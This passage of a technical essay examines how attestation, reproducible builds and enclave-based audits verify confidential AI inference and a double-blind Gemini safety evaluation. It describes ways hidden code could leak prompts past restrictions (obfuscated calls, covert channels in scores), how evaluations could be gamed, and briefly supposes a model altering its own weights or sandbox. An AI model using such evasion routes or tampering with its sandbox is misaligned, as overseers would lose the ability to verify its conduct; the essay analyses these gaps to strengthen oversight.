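Reproducible builds would not have prevented some of the other high-severity problems, because these involved data that entered the enclave after the hardware had measured the enclave. Trail of Bits explains that Private Processing read some settings from a file outside the measurement, which a malicious insider at Meta could have used to make the enclave load unreviewed code. The measurement also did not cover the host's description of the machine's hardware, which the enclave's operating system acted on. In both cases the attestation report would have remained valid.

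The small server in the worked example could have had the same fault. Suppose the operator had put `keep_prompts` in a settings file that the server receives after startup. The auditor could then have read all the source, rebuilt the binary and seen `7c3a` in every report while the operator switched prompt storage on and off.

Meta responded with a new bootloader that compares the hardware description with a hash included in the measurement. The settings file stays outside the measurement, but the enclave now accepts only certain settings and rejects values that contain unusual characters. Trail of Bits advises other developers to either measure every input or treat it as potentially hostile.

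The enclaves also switched on the graphics processors' confidential mode without checking their attestation reports, so an insider could have substituted a device that recorded the data. Meta added the check, and the service now waits for it before starting.

### What NCC Group concluded about WhatsApp

Meta also hired NCC Group, another security firm, which spent 115 person-days on the service in the first half of 2025. *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) lists 21 findings. Meta fixed 16, accepted the risk of four and left one open pending further development.

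They judged that Private Processing was close to the best anyone could currently build. But users still had to trust Meta not to put malicious behaviour into any closed-source component, to control who could have releases signed, and not to collude with Cloudflare or Fastly. They wrote that fully verifiable transparency would require open source and reproducible builds for every component. Their access gave them high confidence in the system, but outsiders cannot repeat their review.

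Bakos Lang and colleagues also questioned whether Cloudflare was keeping a transparency log in the usual sense. Meta's documents mentioned "inclusion proofs", which let anyone confirm that an item belongs to an append-only record by recomputing a hash over the whole record. The service seemed to have no such record, and Cloudflare just signed and published items.

They suggested leaving copies of the private weights and prompts with a third party, who could establish exactly what the enclave had been running if someone later raised a concern. American voting-machine laboratories similarly deposit their source code and binaries with the government.

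Some of the weights may be easier to check than this arrangement implies. At the time of the review, the summarization model was Llama 3 8B Instruct, which anyone can download. An outsider could in principle hash the public files and compare the result with the log, if Meta had not altered or repackaged them. This would not work for the model that checks the summaries, because Meta keeps it private.

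The two firms read much of the same code at about the same time, but their findings differed a good deal. Both noticed the unmeasured settings file, but Trail of Bits rated it high severity and NCC Group rated it low. NCC Group found that the host could attach network connections to the enclave, an issue that is not among Trail of Bits' 28 findings. NCC Group's list does not include the unmeasured hardware description.

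Biologists use this kind of overlap to estimate the size of an animal population. By a rough count of the two lists, seven of NCC Group's 21 findings describe a problem that Trail of Bits also reported. If Trail of Bits found a third of NCC Group's problems, its 28 findings might be about a third of all the problems there were:

28 × 21 / 7 = 84.

The two lists together contain about 42 different problems, and the estimate suggests that about as many more went unreported. The method assumes that both firms independently reviewed the same material and that every problem was equally easy to find, which is certainly untrue. Differences in scope make the estimate too high, while obvious problems that both firms would notice make it too low. Most of the unreported problems might also be trivial. Still, the small overlap is a reason not to assume that fixing everything on a reviewer's list leaves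 a system free of serious flaws.

### Google's Private AI Compute

Google announced Private AI Compute in November 2025. It runs Gemini models on Google's servers for features that need more computing power than a phone has. The launch announcement, *Private AI Compute*, gives the examples of summaries in the Recorder app and Magic Cue, which makes suggestions on Pixel 10 phones.

NCC Group also reviewed this service. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang et al., 2025) describes 100 person-days of work by ten consultants. They spent 21 of those days on the overall architecture, 64 on selected components and 15 on preparing the public report. That report summarises more detailed ones that only Google received, and it includes a section of comments from Google.

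The consultants read the full code of the frontend server, which receives requests from phones. They also examined the encryption between phones and servers, the relay that hides users' network addresses, parts of the transparency log, and the rules for administrators' access and outgoing connections. Their scope excluded the phone apps and the enclave platform based on AMD's SEV-SNP. According to InfoQ (2025), this platform shields the service's virtual machines from their host and verifies their code through attestation. The review therefore assumed that the platform works correctly, although every measurement depends on it.

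NCC Group had to rely on Google for some questions. Its consultants lacked permission to look at crash data, so Google shared a screen to show them that a crash produced no copy of the server's memory. Google also told them that only three programs handle users' raw data, but Anderson and colleagues could not feasibly confirm that no other program did.

### Who decides which Google software is genuine

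A phone running WhatsApp checks the attestation report itself. Anderson and colleagues describe a different arrangement at Google, where two internal systems stand between the phone and the report:

1. The phone's software contains a public key, and the phone encrypts its request so that only a server able to use the matching private key can read it.
2. Google keeps the private key in a system called Keystore, which uses it only on behalf of servers that present an authorisation token.
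3. Borg Prime, the system that assigns tasks to machines across Google's network, issues the token after it has checked the server's attestation report.

Google therefore holds the reference values and makes the comparison. The servers also run only signed code, according to The Hacker News (2025), but Google performs this check on itself too.

Anderson and colleagues concluded that users have strong protection against a rogue employee, but that Google as an organisation could still expose their data, for example by having Borg Prime approve a modified server that sends out copies. They consider this unavoidable because Google designs the chips that run the models, and those chips have to work on unencrypted data. Some cryptographic methods can compute on data without revealing it, but so far only for simple tasks, and running an AI model takes millions to billions of times more computation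 than those tasks.

That argument shows that users have to trust Google's chips, but not that they have to trust Google's choice of software. Apple also designs its own chips, yet it publishes its server images, and publishing a binary requires no special cryptography.

At launch, Google published a ledger of hashes. It adds the hash of each application binary before that binary serves users. An outsider who reads the ledger has less evidence than the auditor who received `7c3a` without the source, because that auditor also had a signed report from the running machine. Pixel owners can check their phone's network log to see when the phone used the service, but the log does not identify the software that answered.

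Anderson and colleagues state that only Google, and auditors it admits to its internal systems, can verify whether someone has compromised the service. At the time of the review, even those auditors would have had difficulty, because Google's instructions did not explain how to validate the keys that sign log entries. An entry signed with a malicious key would therefore have passed. It was also unclear whether the log covered all the configuration files that affect security.

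Google's technical brief addresses "external verifiability" by noting that an outside auditor validated the first release's design. It calls this a foundation and promises more transparency later. In its comments in NCC Group's report, Google said future releases would let experts inspect attestation evidence from phones and servers and confirm that it contains only binaries open to third-party inspection. Google also planned more audits and rewards for researchers who find flaws.

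### How long a review remains valid

| | WhatsApp Private Processing | Google Private AI Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' access to source | Full source of the app and the enclave images | Full source of the frontend server, selected parts of the rest |
| Public binaries | Enclave images planned, weights and prompts withheld | Hashes only at launch, wider inspection planned |
| Main exclusions | AMD and NVIDIA firmware, Fastly's and Cloudflare's systems | AMD-based enclave platform, phone apps |
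| Who checks the server's measurement | The user's phone, with a proof signed by Cloudflare | Google's Borg Prime |
| Follow-up on findings | Both firms tested Meta's fixes | All 11 findings listed as "reported", with no retest |

Meta gave its reviewers wider access, and more of its system is open to outside checks. But neither company's reviews extend to later releases. A customer would struggle to work out which release the reviews cover, because neither report describes the code in a way that can be looked up in a log of measurements. Hess and colleagues list the components they examined and the programming languages, but give no hashes of the images. Bakos Lang and colleagues say they read the versions of two Meta repositories that were current when their work began.

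Private Processing changed considerably even while Trail of Bits was involved. Between the February review and the end of the fix reviews in May, Meta replaced the bootloader and switched from PyTorch to vLLM to run its models. The consultants confirmed that the switch removed an unsafe way of loading models. They had five engineer-days to check fixes for all 28 findings, so they presumably did not review vLLM itself. By default, vLLM compiles kernels after startup, and the fix review does not mention whether Meta left that setting on.

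If Meta released a new image every three weeks, the lifetime of a proof, it would have released 15 between Trail of Bits' last visit and the announcement of the firm's results about 45 weeks later, on 7 April 2026. The firm would not have seen any of them. Some of what it learned, such as its analysis of the design, would still apply, but customers would not know which parts of the code had changed.

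Hess and colleagues recommended further reviews as the system developed, though these could be narrower than the original. They also wanted Meta to commit to a maximum delay between logging an image and publishing it. If Meta had to hold an image back, for instance while it fixed a vulnerability, they recommended that an independent reviewer examine the changes and publicly attest to the results.

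A company that never publishes its images could use the same procedure for every release, and the cost would depend mostly on how much code changed. But the reviewer would first need evidence that the source she read produced the image with that measurement. The consultants at WhatsApp lacked this evidence when they began, even though they had full access.

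## Opening the serving code and keeping only the weights closed

An AI company can publish its server's source code and withhold only the weights, instead of showing secret code to a hired reviewer. Anyone can then rebuild the server. The server loads the weights as data and rejects any file that doesn't match a hash in its measured configuration.

Suppose the operator in the worked example adds the line `weights = e41c`, which gives the hash of its secret model. The auditor rebuilds the server with that line, gets the measurement `52d0`, and sees the same value in the service's attestation report. A week later the report contains `a6f3`. The operator says it has only installed a new model, with the hash `903b`. The auditor changes that line, rebuilds, and gets `a6f3`. She now knows the server's code is the same and the model is different, although she has seen neither model.

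### How a launch measurement can cover weights that load later

The hardware measures an enclave when it starts, before the weights are loaded from disk, so the measurement does not cover the weights themselves. Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs openly available models in enclaves, solves this by including the expected hash of the weights, and the code that enforces it, in the measurement.

Whoever controls the machine could change the disk after a one-time check of the file and before the server reads it, so Tinfoil checks each piece of the file as the server reads it, using a Merkle tree. Its software splits the weights into blocks of 4,096 bytes and hashes each block. It then packs the hashes into new blocks, 128 to a block, hashes those, and repeats until a single "root hash" remains, which depends on every block.

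Tinfoil's example is a 140-gigabyte model, which has about 34 million blocks. Dividing repeatedly by 128 and rounding up gives the number of blocks at each level:

34,200,000 → 267,000 → 2,087 → 17 → 1.

To check one block of weights, the computer hashes that block and the four blocks of hashes above it, and doesn't have to reread the other 140 gigabytes. The tree increases the file's size by about

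1/128 + 1/128² + 1/128³ + … = 1/127 ≈ 0.8%,

which is also the figure Tinfoil measured.

dm-verity, a part of the Linux kernel, makes this check on every read and returns an error if a block doesn't match. The root hash is in the kernel's startup command, which the launch measurement covers. In a worst-case test, loading a model from a fast disk took about 80% longer with the check on. Once the weights are in the graphics processor's memory, the check no longer slows anything down.

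Tinfoil's root hash covers a complete file system, including the file names. It would therefore expose the renaming trick that WhatsApp's folder hash missed.

Packaging the weights is a build step, and it has to be reproducible for others to get the same root hash. Tinfoil's *modelwrap* (2026) runs the packaging tools at fixed versions inside a container with a fixed hash. If the weights are public, anyone can download them, package them and compare the root hash. If the weights are private, customers can confirm only that they are getting the same model each time.

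### Which parts of dstack can be rebuilt

The server also has to be rebuildable. dstack, the enclave platform that Zhou and colleagues presented in 2025, uses reproducible builds for some components and a substitute method for others.

| Component | What it does | How its developers build it |
|---|---|---|
| dstack-OS | Starts the enclave and runs applications in it | Reproducibly |
| dstack-KMS | Gives approved applications their encryption keys | Inside an enclave |
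| dstack-Gateway | Forwards users' requests to applications | Inside an enclave |

The developers made dstack-OS from a few components and published its source. They build it with Yocto, according to zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack*. Yocto is one of the stricter build systems that did comparatively well in the study of 115 deployments. All dstack applications share this operating system, so a reviewer who has checked it once can focus on the application.

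A developer lists an application's containers and settings in a short file, then registers the hash of that file and of the container images in a program on a blockchain. On Intel's TDX, the operating system adds the application's images to the last measurement register. The key service gives keys only to enclaves whose measurements match the registered hash.

The blockchain program can also require several signatures before it accepts a new version, and Zhou and colleagues suggest security auditors as possible signers. The paper gives no method for hashing model weights. But a company that encrypted its weights with a dstack key could give its auditor a veto over new versions, because a version without the auditor's signature could not decrypt the weights.

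Zhou and colleagues consider reproducible builds impractical for many complex applications. They instead offer "In-CC Build", a form of attestable build in which dstack-OS fetches an exact snapshot of the source inside an enclave, compiles it there, and includes a measurement of the result in the attestation report.

The paper is inconsistent about how the key service is built. Its component table lists an In-CC Build, but another passage describes a reproducible build. An auditor would need to know which is correct, since only a reproducible build lets her check the binary on her own machine.

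### How Tinfoil publishes a deployment

Tinfoil combines a public server with a weight hash in a service that customers can buy. Each deployment has a public configuration file. The example in Tinfoil's *Model weights* is for a Gemma model from Google, and gives the exact version of the model, its root hash, the hash of a container with the vLLM serving engine, and the command that starts the engine. Tinfoil's *Backend infrastructure* describes the process from this file to a customer's request:

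1. Tinfoil puts the file in a public code repository on GitHub.
2. An automated job on GitHub builds the release, computes the measurement it should have, and records this in a public transparency log.
3. The enclave starts, and the hardware measures the firmware, the kernel and the startup command, which contains the file's hash.
4. The startup program checks the file against that hash, checks the graphics processor's attestation, and opens the weights through dm-verity.
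5. The customer's software compares the signed measurement with the one in the log, and sends data only if they match.

Tinfoil acknowledges that the log records which binary GitHub built but doesn't prove that the binary matches the published source. The company says its virtual machine image is reproducible byte for byte, so an auditor can check the match by rebuilding the image.

The vLLM container is harder to verify. The hash in the configuration file fixes which container runs, but doesn't show which source code produced it. The example also gives the container temporary folders it can run programs from, presumably so that vLLM can compile kernels after startup. By default these folders are empty after every restart, so vLLM can't load an unreviewed kernel cached there during an earlier run.

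vLLM's "eager" setting, which turns late compilation off, costs a lot of speed. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, report a test in which a job took 0.494 seconds in an enclave with vLLM's normal settings and 2.114 seconds in eager mode. They attribute the difference to CUDA Graphs, recorded sequences of GPU instructions that eager mode cannot use.

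Customers' requests first reach a router in its own enclave, which verifies the machines that run the models. Tinfoil compiles the list of approved repositories into the router, so changing which repository serves a model also changes the router's measurement. But a customer who names only a repository will automatically accept newer releases from it. The customer has to specify a release to insist on the one an auditor reviewed, and Tinfoil still describes that feature as beta.

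Tinfoil's billing and account systems are closed source. The router sends them token counts and other usage data but no prompts or answers, and anyone can confirm this by reading the router's source. Most of the evidence for the whole arrangement comes from Tinfoil itself and concerns models that anyone can download.

### What an audit of Venice's route found

Juraj Bednar, in *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, examined a service built on dstack in August 2026. Venice, which sells access to many AI models, offers an option that encrypts prompts on the user's computer. An enclave run by Phala, called the gateway, decrypts each prompt and passes it to an inference router, which sends it to a machine with a graphics processor. Bednar, who wrote a program that lets customers check Venice's attestation, verified the chain as far as the second hop. He also found several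 weaknesses:

- The gateway ran a development version of the dstack image.
- It compiled its code at startup with the help of a persistent cache, instead of running a fixed binary that the attestation measured.
- Someone could have given themselves a remote login with full administrator rights, and the attestation did not show whether anyone had.
- The measured settings allowed public logs and detailed error messages, which could expose fragments of failed requests.
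- On Venice's route, the system recorded its checks of the next machine but did not refuse to continue if a check failed.
- The attestation did not cover the serving software or the model weights.

Compiling at startup isn't necessarily a fault, since dstack's In-CC Build also compiles inside an enclave. But a cache that survives restarts can supply code left over from an earlier version. Bednar does not report that anyone tampered with the cache or logged in.

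The last item on the list is the most serious for an auditor of the model, because customers could get good evidence about where the gateway decrypted their prompts but none about which weights produced the answers. Bednar still considers the attestation much better evidence than an ordinary provider's promise not to keep logs.

### A design for an owner with secret weights

A further problem is that the owner of secret weights won't send them to a server until she knows it can't leak them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) proposes a design for a model owner who uses another company's machines.

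The enclave runs a generic program that can load and run many models. This program must not contain the owner's secrets, since other people can examine it. The weights and the architecture (the order and layout of the model's mathematical operations) arrive as encrypted data. The enclave sends an attestation report containing a new public key to a key service. If the report is valid, the key service encrypts the model's decryption key with that public key, so only this enclave can read it.

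Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that the parties do not trust each other. Each has its own reason to check the enclave program, and whether it can do so depends on how widely the source is available:

| Party | What it wants to rule out | If the owner and provider share the source | If the source is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model owner | The program leaks the weights or architecture | Can check | Can check |
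| Service provider | The program leaks its customers' data | Can check | Can check |
| Customer | The program leaks or keeps prompts and answers | Cannot check | Can check |

An outside auditor is in the customer's position unless the companies let her in.

The parties then need evidence that the binary matches the source. They can each rebuild the binary and compare results, use analysis tools to compare it with the source, or adopt a binary from an independent project that others have already checked. No single party should control the build without such a check, because a model owner could add code that copies prompts and a service provider could add code that copies weights.

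NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* describes an arrangement in which the model provider builds the whole image, including the inference server. A changed server cannot get the production keys until someone approves its new measurement. This protects the weights well but gives customers no independent evidence about the source code.

The cloud provider's own key service is the most convenient choice for holding the decryption key, but anyone who took over the model owner's cloud account could change the service's rules and decrypt the weights. The owner also has to withdraw approval from old versions of the enclave program, because an attacker could otherwise start one with a known flaw and use it to obtain the key.

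The generic program should make frequent releases easier to audit. Pattern Labs and Anthropic expect a well-designed one would rarely need to change, so a company could install a new model every week without giving reviewers new code to read.

But the same program can run many models, so its measurement alone doesn't show which one is running. The paper is mainly about keeping models and data secret, which doesn't require customers to know which model is running. For an audit, the company would have to add a hash of the weights to the measured configuration, as Tinfoil does.

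### What a weight hash leaves open

A weight hash identifies a file but gives no information about how the model behaves, such as whether it inserts flaws into the code it writes for certain customers. The auditor therefore has to test the model and confirm that the tested file has the same hash as the one in service. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues propose running the tests inside an enclave, which can sign the scores while keeping the model secret.

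If the company then retrains the model even slightly, the hash changes and the test results no longer apply.

The measured configuration would also have to cover the system prompt, sampling settings and any filters, since these affect the answers. If the company wants to keep its filters secret, the auditor has another hidden file to test.

The secret file might also contain code. PyTorch's traditional file format can run code when a program opens it, so a server that loads a weights file without safeguards could execute hidden instructions. An encrypted architecture description poses a similar risk, because a sufficiently flexible description of a model is itself a program.

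Publishing the server code lets a reviewer check what the server allows the secret architecture code to do. If that code can request only arithmetic and has no access to the network or disk, it cannot send a prompt to a third party, although it can still change the answers.

### Whether developers would publish the server

Leading AI companies may not want to publish their serving code. McCann-Sayles and Verma write that even the size of the weights or of the serving code can be highly sensitive. In the audits they propose, the company loads its own inference software and weights into the enclave, and both stay secret. They work for Tinfoil, which sells a platform for such audits, so their account is a vendor's view of what its potential customers want.

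Tinfoil's own weight references show how easily a size can leak. The reference in the Gemma example consists of the root hash, the number 62,578,683,904 and an identifier. The number is the size of the packaged model in bytes. If each weight takes up two bytes, the model has about

62,578,683,904 / 2 ≈ 31.3 billion

weights, and its name is in fact Gemma 4 31B. A company that published such a reference for a secret model would reveal roughly how large the model was, even if it encrypted the package. It could probably hide the size by adding unused data to the file.

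Custom GPU kernels are harder to hide. If a model uses an unusual method to save memory, its server needs kernels written for that method, and competitors could learn about it by reading them. A generic program with an encrypted architecture avoids revealing the method, but may run the model more slowly. The company could put its fast kernels in the encrypted package too, but the enclave would then be running secret code again.

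At least one developer of commercial models, Cohere, says that it has opened its server. Its *Remote Attestation* states that the virtual machine image, container rules and inference workload of its encrypted service are all open source and reproducibly built. It lists measurements of the firmware, kernel, workload and container rules, but does not mention a hash of the weights. Google also tried to run a Gemini model on open components in the test described in the next section.

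## Restricting what hidden code can do: a double-blind test of a Gemini model

An evaluator who wants to test a company's secret model often keeps her test prompts secret too. If the company sees the prompts, they may end up in its next model's training data and inflate that model's score. In 2026 Google and four other organisations tried to protect both the model and the prompts by running a Gemini model and a private set of prompts in the same enclave. Google's inference code was also secret, so they needed a way to stop it from sending out the prompts without letting the evaluator read all of the code.

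Leaked test prompts seem to be common. Trask and colleagues, who wrote the technical paper on the test, cite research that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of 31 models. An evaluator who uses a company's ordinary interface sends the company her prompts in readable form. The company can promise in a contract not to log them, but she has to trust that no copy ends up in a later training run. She could ask for the weights instead, but Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator who has received a leading model's weights just to protect a benchmark.

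The evaluator in the main test was AVERI, a non-profit institute that campaigns for outside audits of AI companies. Its founder, Miles Brundage, previously led policy research at OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks, supplied the prompts, and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy tools, supplied the software that coordinated the test. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own prompts. The participants wrote the paper themselves, and half of its 30 authors list Google as an affiliation.

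### Why agreeing on the code was not enough

Two parties who don't trust each other can share an enclave if both can read its program. Trask and colleagues give the classic example of two millionaires who want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. One of them starts an enclave with a public program that accepts two balances, reports which is larger, deletes both and shuts down. Each millionaire checks the attestation report before sending a balance. The request for the report includes a fresh random number, which the signed reply must contain, so nobody can pass off an old report as new.

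*TRUCE* (2024) proposed using enclaves in this way for AI benchmarks. The company and the evaluator would each encrypt their material so that only the enclave could read it. OpenMined tried a similar arrangement that year with staff from Anthropic and Britain's AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, 2024) calls it a small-scale test. The enclave certified that it had run only code that both sides had approved, and the evaluation took less than two hours once the model and data were in place, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025).

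But Anthropic could read the evaluation code, and the trial involved no real secrets. The model was GPT-2, which anyone can download, and the data were five rows from a public set of biology questions.

With a commercial model, the evaluator can't read the whole program before she approves it. Trask and colleagues' solution relies on the fact that secret code consists of small operations that are not secret. A model's design may be valuable, but the code that runs it mostly adds, multiplies and rearranges numbers with functions from public libraries such as PyTorch. The owner can black out the parts that reveal the design, and a tool called syft-restrict checks that these parts call only functions on an approved list. The approved functions work on data inside the enclave and cannot send it anywhere.

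The evaluator reads the visible code and receives a signed statement that the hidden parts passed the check. She can hide parts of her own evaluation code in the same way.

### A permitted call and a refused one

Suppose the company has blacked out two lines of its server's code. The lines are invented. The variable `x` holds the evaluator's prompt, converted to numbers.

| Hidden line | What it does | Result of the check |
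|---|---|---|
| `y = torch.add(x, b)` | Adds the numbers in `b` to those in `x` and keeps the result in memory | Permitted |
| `requests.post(address, data=x)` | Sends `x` to a web address | Refused |

If the program contained only the first line, the evaluator would learn that the hidden part makes approved calls, but not what `b` contains. The program would fail the check if it contained the second line.

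The list has to name individual functions, because approving all of PyTorch would let data out through functions such as `torch.save`, which writes a file, and `torch.distributed.send`, which passes data to another machine. The tool must also refuse code that hides which function it is calling. For example, the Python expression `getattr(torch, "sa" + "ve")` fetches `torch.save` without containing that name. Somebody also has to review the libraries to check that each function on the list does only what the evaluator thinks it does.

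Human approval is a poor substitute for a check like this. Earlier versions of OpenMined's software ran any approved code without looking for dangerous operations or isolating it from the rest of the server, according to GitLab's security advisory *CVE-2026-31220* (2026). The Gemini test used a later version.

Information can also leave through the results. The two sides choose in advance who receives them. Suppose that the company gets a pass or fail for each of 1,000 prompts. Hidden code could deliberately pass or fail each one to spell out a message of 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, which is enough for a short prompt. If the company received only the total number of passes, the message could contain at most

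log₂(1001) ≈ 10 bits,

or about one letter. In the design that Trask and colleagues describe, only the evaluator receives the scores, and only as totals.

The company has to be even more careful with the evaluator's hidden code, because the evaluator does receive results. The code could use simple arithmetic to copy the model's weights into an output labelled as a score, so the company needs to limit what the code returns as well as which functions it calls.

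A more serious limitation for an auditor is that the check restricts only where data can go, so the hidden code can still change the model's answers. The permitted line in the table could add a number to the model's score for the words that begin a refusal, much as Camargo's example favoured one brand over another. The model would then refuse dangerous requests more often during the test than it does for customers, even though every call was on the list.

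### How the pilot ran

OpenMined's software, PySyft, manages the exchange in roughly these steps:

1. One side rents the enclave and starts it. That side can also switch it off, but has no other special powers.
2. Both sides request a signed report of the software in the enclave and check it.
3. Each side can upload a mock version of its model or benchmark, so that the other can write code that works with it.
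4. Both upload their real material, with any redactions, and review each other's code.
5. The enclave runs the program once both have approved it, then releases the results to whoever they agreed should have them.

The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models. It ran on a single NVIDIA H100 graphics processor in a Google Cloud machine, with Intel's TDX protecting the main processor's memory. Google's usual model-serving program exchanged data with the rest of the software through Unix domain sockets, which connect programs on the same machine without a network. The weights entered the enclave during startup.

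The prompts came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark with more than 24,000 prompts in 12 hazard categories, according to MLCommons. AVERI used some prompts from a reserve set that no model had processed. They covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's responses and had its own staff judge them. MLCommons normally uses a group of specially tuned models as judges, so AVERI's scores might not be comparable with other systems' grades.

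The Singapore institute used its prompts to try to elicit harmful content specific to Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the responses. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) make much the same claim in Google DeepMind's announcement of 27 August, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*.

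Trask and colleagues do not report scores, the number of prompts or the running time. They write that the method adds less than 5% to the computation, but they take this figure from a 2023 NVIDIA article and report no measurement of their own. They found legal agreements and code review a bigger obstacle than computing costs. If so, faster chips would do little to make such tests routine.

### Hidden code that escaped the restrictions

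The pilot did not fully apply the method it was meant to demonstrate. To restrict all the hidden code, Google would have had to run Gemini using only components from open-source libraries. Google relied on proprietary ones, and replacing them was too large an engineering task for the project. Some of Google's code therefore ran without being inspected by AVERI or restricted by the approved list. AVERI knew this and accepted it.

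That code could in principle have sent out the prompts. The Unix sockets make this a little less likely, because they let the serving program work without a network connection. But a program that uses a local socket can still open a network connection, unless the operating system denies it all network access. With such a rule in place, AVERI could check the rule instead of reading Google's code, though it would also have to make sure that the program couldn't pass data to another program with network access. Trask and colleagues say an enclave needs restrictions on outgoing messages, but do not say exactly which ones applied to Google's serving program.

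A rule of this kind is useful only if the operating system enforces it. AVERI could not rebuild the operating system because each build takes private signing keys as inputs. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that AVERI could not rebuild this layer, although their method calls for a reproducible build of every layer above the closed firmware.

### Why a private signing key blocks a rebuild

Developers sign software so that a computer can reject files from anyone else. The Linux kernel, for example, can check the signatures on its modules against a certificate built into it. By default, a build that signs all the modules generates a new key each time, so no two builds match. Keeping the same key would let the developer repeat the build, but outsiders still couldn't. As the Linux kernel documentation's *Reproducible builds* points out, publishing the key with the source would presumably defeat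 the purpose of signing, since anyone could then sign a malicious module.

The documentation suggests splitting the build so that the parts nobody else can reproduce become inputs. Let m be a compiled module and s its signature. The hash of the finished file is

H(m, s).

Anyone can produce m from the source, but only the developer can produce s. If the developer publishes s, an outsider can attach it to her own copy of m and compute the hash without the key. She can also check that s is a valid signature for m, which makes it hard to hide malicious code in s.

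Alden (2025), in *Hash-based module integrity checking*, describes a proposed Linux patch by Thomas Weißschuh that would remove the key altogether by checking modules against hashes computed during the build instead of signatures. Either approach might help Google, but Trask and colleagues do not say which parts of its system depend on private keys.

For now, AVERI has to trust that Google's image matches the published source. Trask and colleagues note that outsiders have validated the build process. Google also commissioned a security assessment of the platform, Confidential Space, in spring 2025. According to NCC Group's *Public Report*, it consisted mainly of tests on the running system. Neither check lets an evaluator confirm that the particular image she is using matches the source. According to Google Cloud's *Confidential Space images*, each image is the latest version for about a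 month, so an evaluator who repeats a test later may have to trust a new one.

### Google as its own verifier

AVERI also depended on Google to sign and verify the attestation report. Google Cloud says its verification service collects endorsements from chip makers and keeps its own reference values and rules for accepting a machine.

Google also provided the cloud, owned the model and supplied the guest system. A dishonest Google could in principle have approved a false report without colluding with Intel or NVIDIA, which weakens an enclave's usual protection.

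An evaluator could reduce this risk by having someone else check the report. NCC Group lists Intel's Tiber Trust Authority, an independent verification service, among the services connected to Confidential Space. For Google's ordinary confidential virtual machines, open-source tools can also fetch reports directly. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* also describes reports signed by a software module that Google manages, so the evaluator would need a report signed by the hardware instead.

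The table shows how each gap affects the two promises of secrecy.

| Gap | Google's weights stay hidden from AVERI | AVERI's prompts stay hidden from Google |
|---|---|---|
| Some of Google's code was neither inspected nor restricted | Unaffected | Depends on network restrictions around the code, or on trust in Google |
| Outsiders cannot rebuild the guest system | Little affected, since Google supplies the system | Depends on the image matching its public source |
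| Google verifies the attestation | Little affected | Depends on Google reporting honestly |

All the gaps weaken AVERI's protection much more than Google's. The pilot still gives good evidence that Google's weights stayed hidden. It probably also made an accidental leak of the prompts much less likely than in an ordinary test, because the prompts never passed in readable form through Google's usual interface and logs. But AVERI had less protection against a deliberate attempt by Google to read the prompts than the paper's phrase "cryptographic guarantees" implies.

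Trask and colleagues also speculate that such enclaves could make it safer to test models with strong hacking skills. They suggest that if a model altered its weights or its sandbox, the hash would no longer match and the machine would stop at once. A launch measurement would not detect such tampering, because later changes do not alter it. They themselves warn that an administrator with a remote login could change the code after the enclave has sent out its signed hash. To catch a model making such changes, the enclave would have to keep checking its software while the model ran.

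### Whether AVERI tested the model that customers use

Isaac and colleagues compare a benchmark to an exam whose questions the student must not see beforehand. Exams also require checking the student's identity, but the pilot gave outsiders no reliable way to check which model was being tested. Google supplied weights that it said were Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. It could have supplied a more cautious version without breaking any promise about secrecy. Google had no obvious reason to do this in a pilot with no published scores, but a company might if a regulator's approval depended on the result.

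To link the test to the public service, the evaluator would need evidence that both run the same weights and serving program. In the enclave, measured code could check the weights' hash, as Tinfoil's does, and include it in the signed results. The evaluator could also fix the version of the serving program, because Google Cloud already lets someone withhold data unless a container has a particular hash, according to its *Attestation assertions*. The public service would then have to attest to the same hashes, but Google's does not offer attestation.

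Even an honest company might be unable to produce matching hashes. Google also runs Gemini on chips it designed itself, and a program compiled for those chips has different bytes from one compiled for an NVIDIA H100. If Google stores the weights at a different precision on its own chips, the hash of the weights changes too. Someone would then have to verify the conversion between the two formats, perhaps by repeating it inside an enclave.

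Filters and system prompts could also differ. According to its *Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite Model Card*, Google produced its published scores by running the model through its developer interface with default sampling settings. The enclave used a separate installation, and the paper does not specify which filters or system prompt it included. A filter that blocks questions about weapons could greatly change a safety score, even with identical weights.

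The evaluator can get some evidence by sending the same prompts to the enclave and to the public service and comparing the answers. She could not use the secret prompts, since that would reveal them, but she could use the 1,200 AILuminate prompts that MLCommons has published. A large difference would show that something had changed. Similar answers would prove less, because hidden code could recognise the published prompts and treat them differently, and because outside tests often fail to detect small changes to a model.

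A company could also improve its score by choosing which model to submit. Trask and colleagues mention a leading company that tested 27 private variants on a public leaderboard and then published the best one. Keeping the prompts secret does not prevent this if the company can request repeated tests and see the scores. The evaluator could limit this by publishing the result of every test with the hash of the weights she tested.

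The results also become outdated as companies release new models. Google published an evaluation of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in March 2026 (*Model Evaluation*, 2026), five months before it announced the test of version 2.5. Customers who had moved to the newer model by August would have learned little about it from AVERI's results, even if the hashes for version 2.5 had matched.

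## Building and auditing private code inside an enclave

In the Gemini test, AVERI could not read all of Google's code or rebuild the operating system underneath it. An attestable audit and an attestable build could in principle do both for an outsider, who would check the signed results without seeing the code.

### How an attestable build works

Hugenroth and colleagues, in *Attestable builds*, designed a build service that people can rely on without trusting whoever runs it. Each build goes as follows:

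1. The host computer starts a fresh enclave from a public image that includes the compilers. Anyone can compute this image's measurement in advance.
2. A supervising program in the enclave opens a sandbox, a closed-off area for code that the supervisor doesn't trust.
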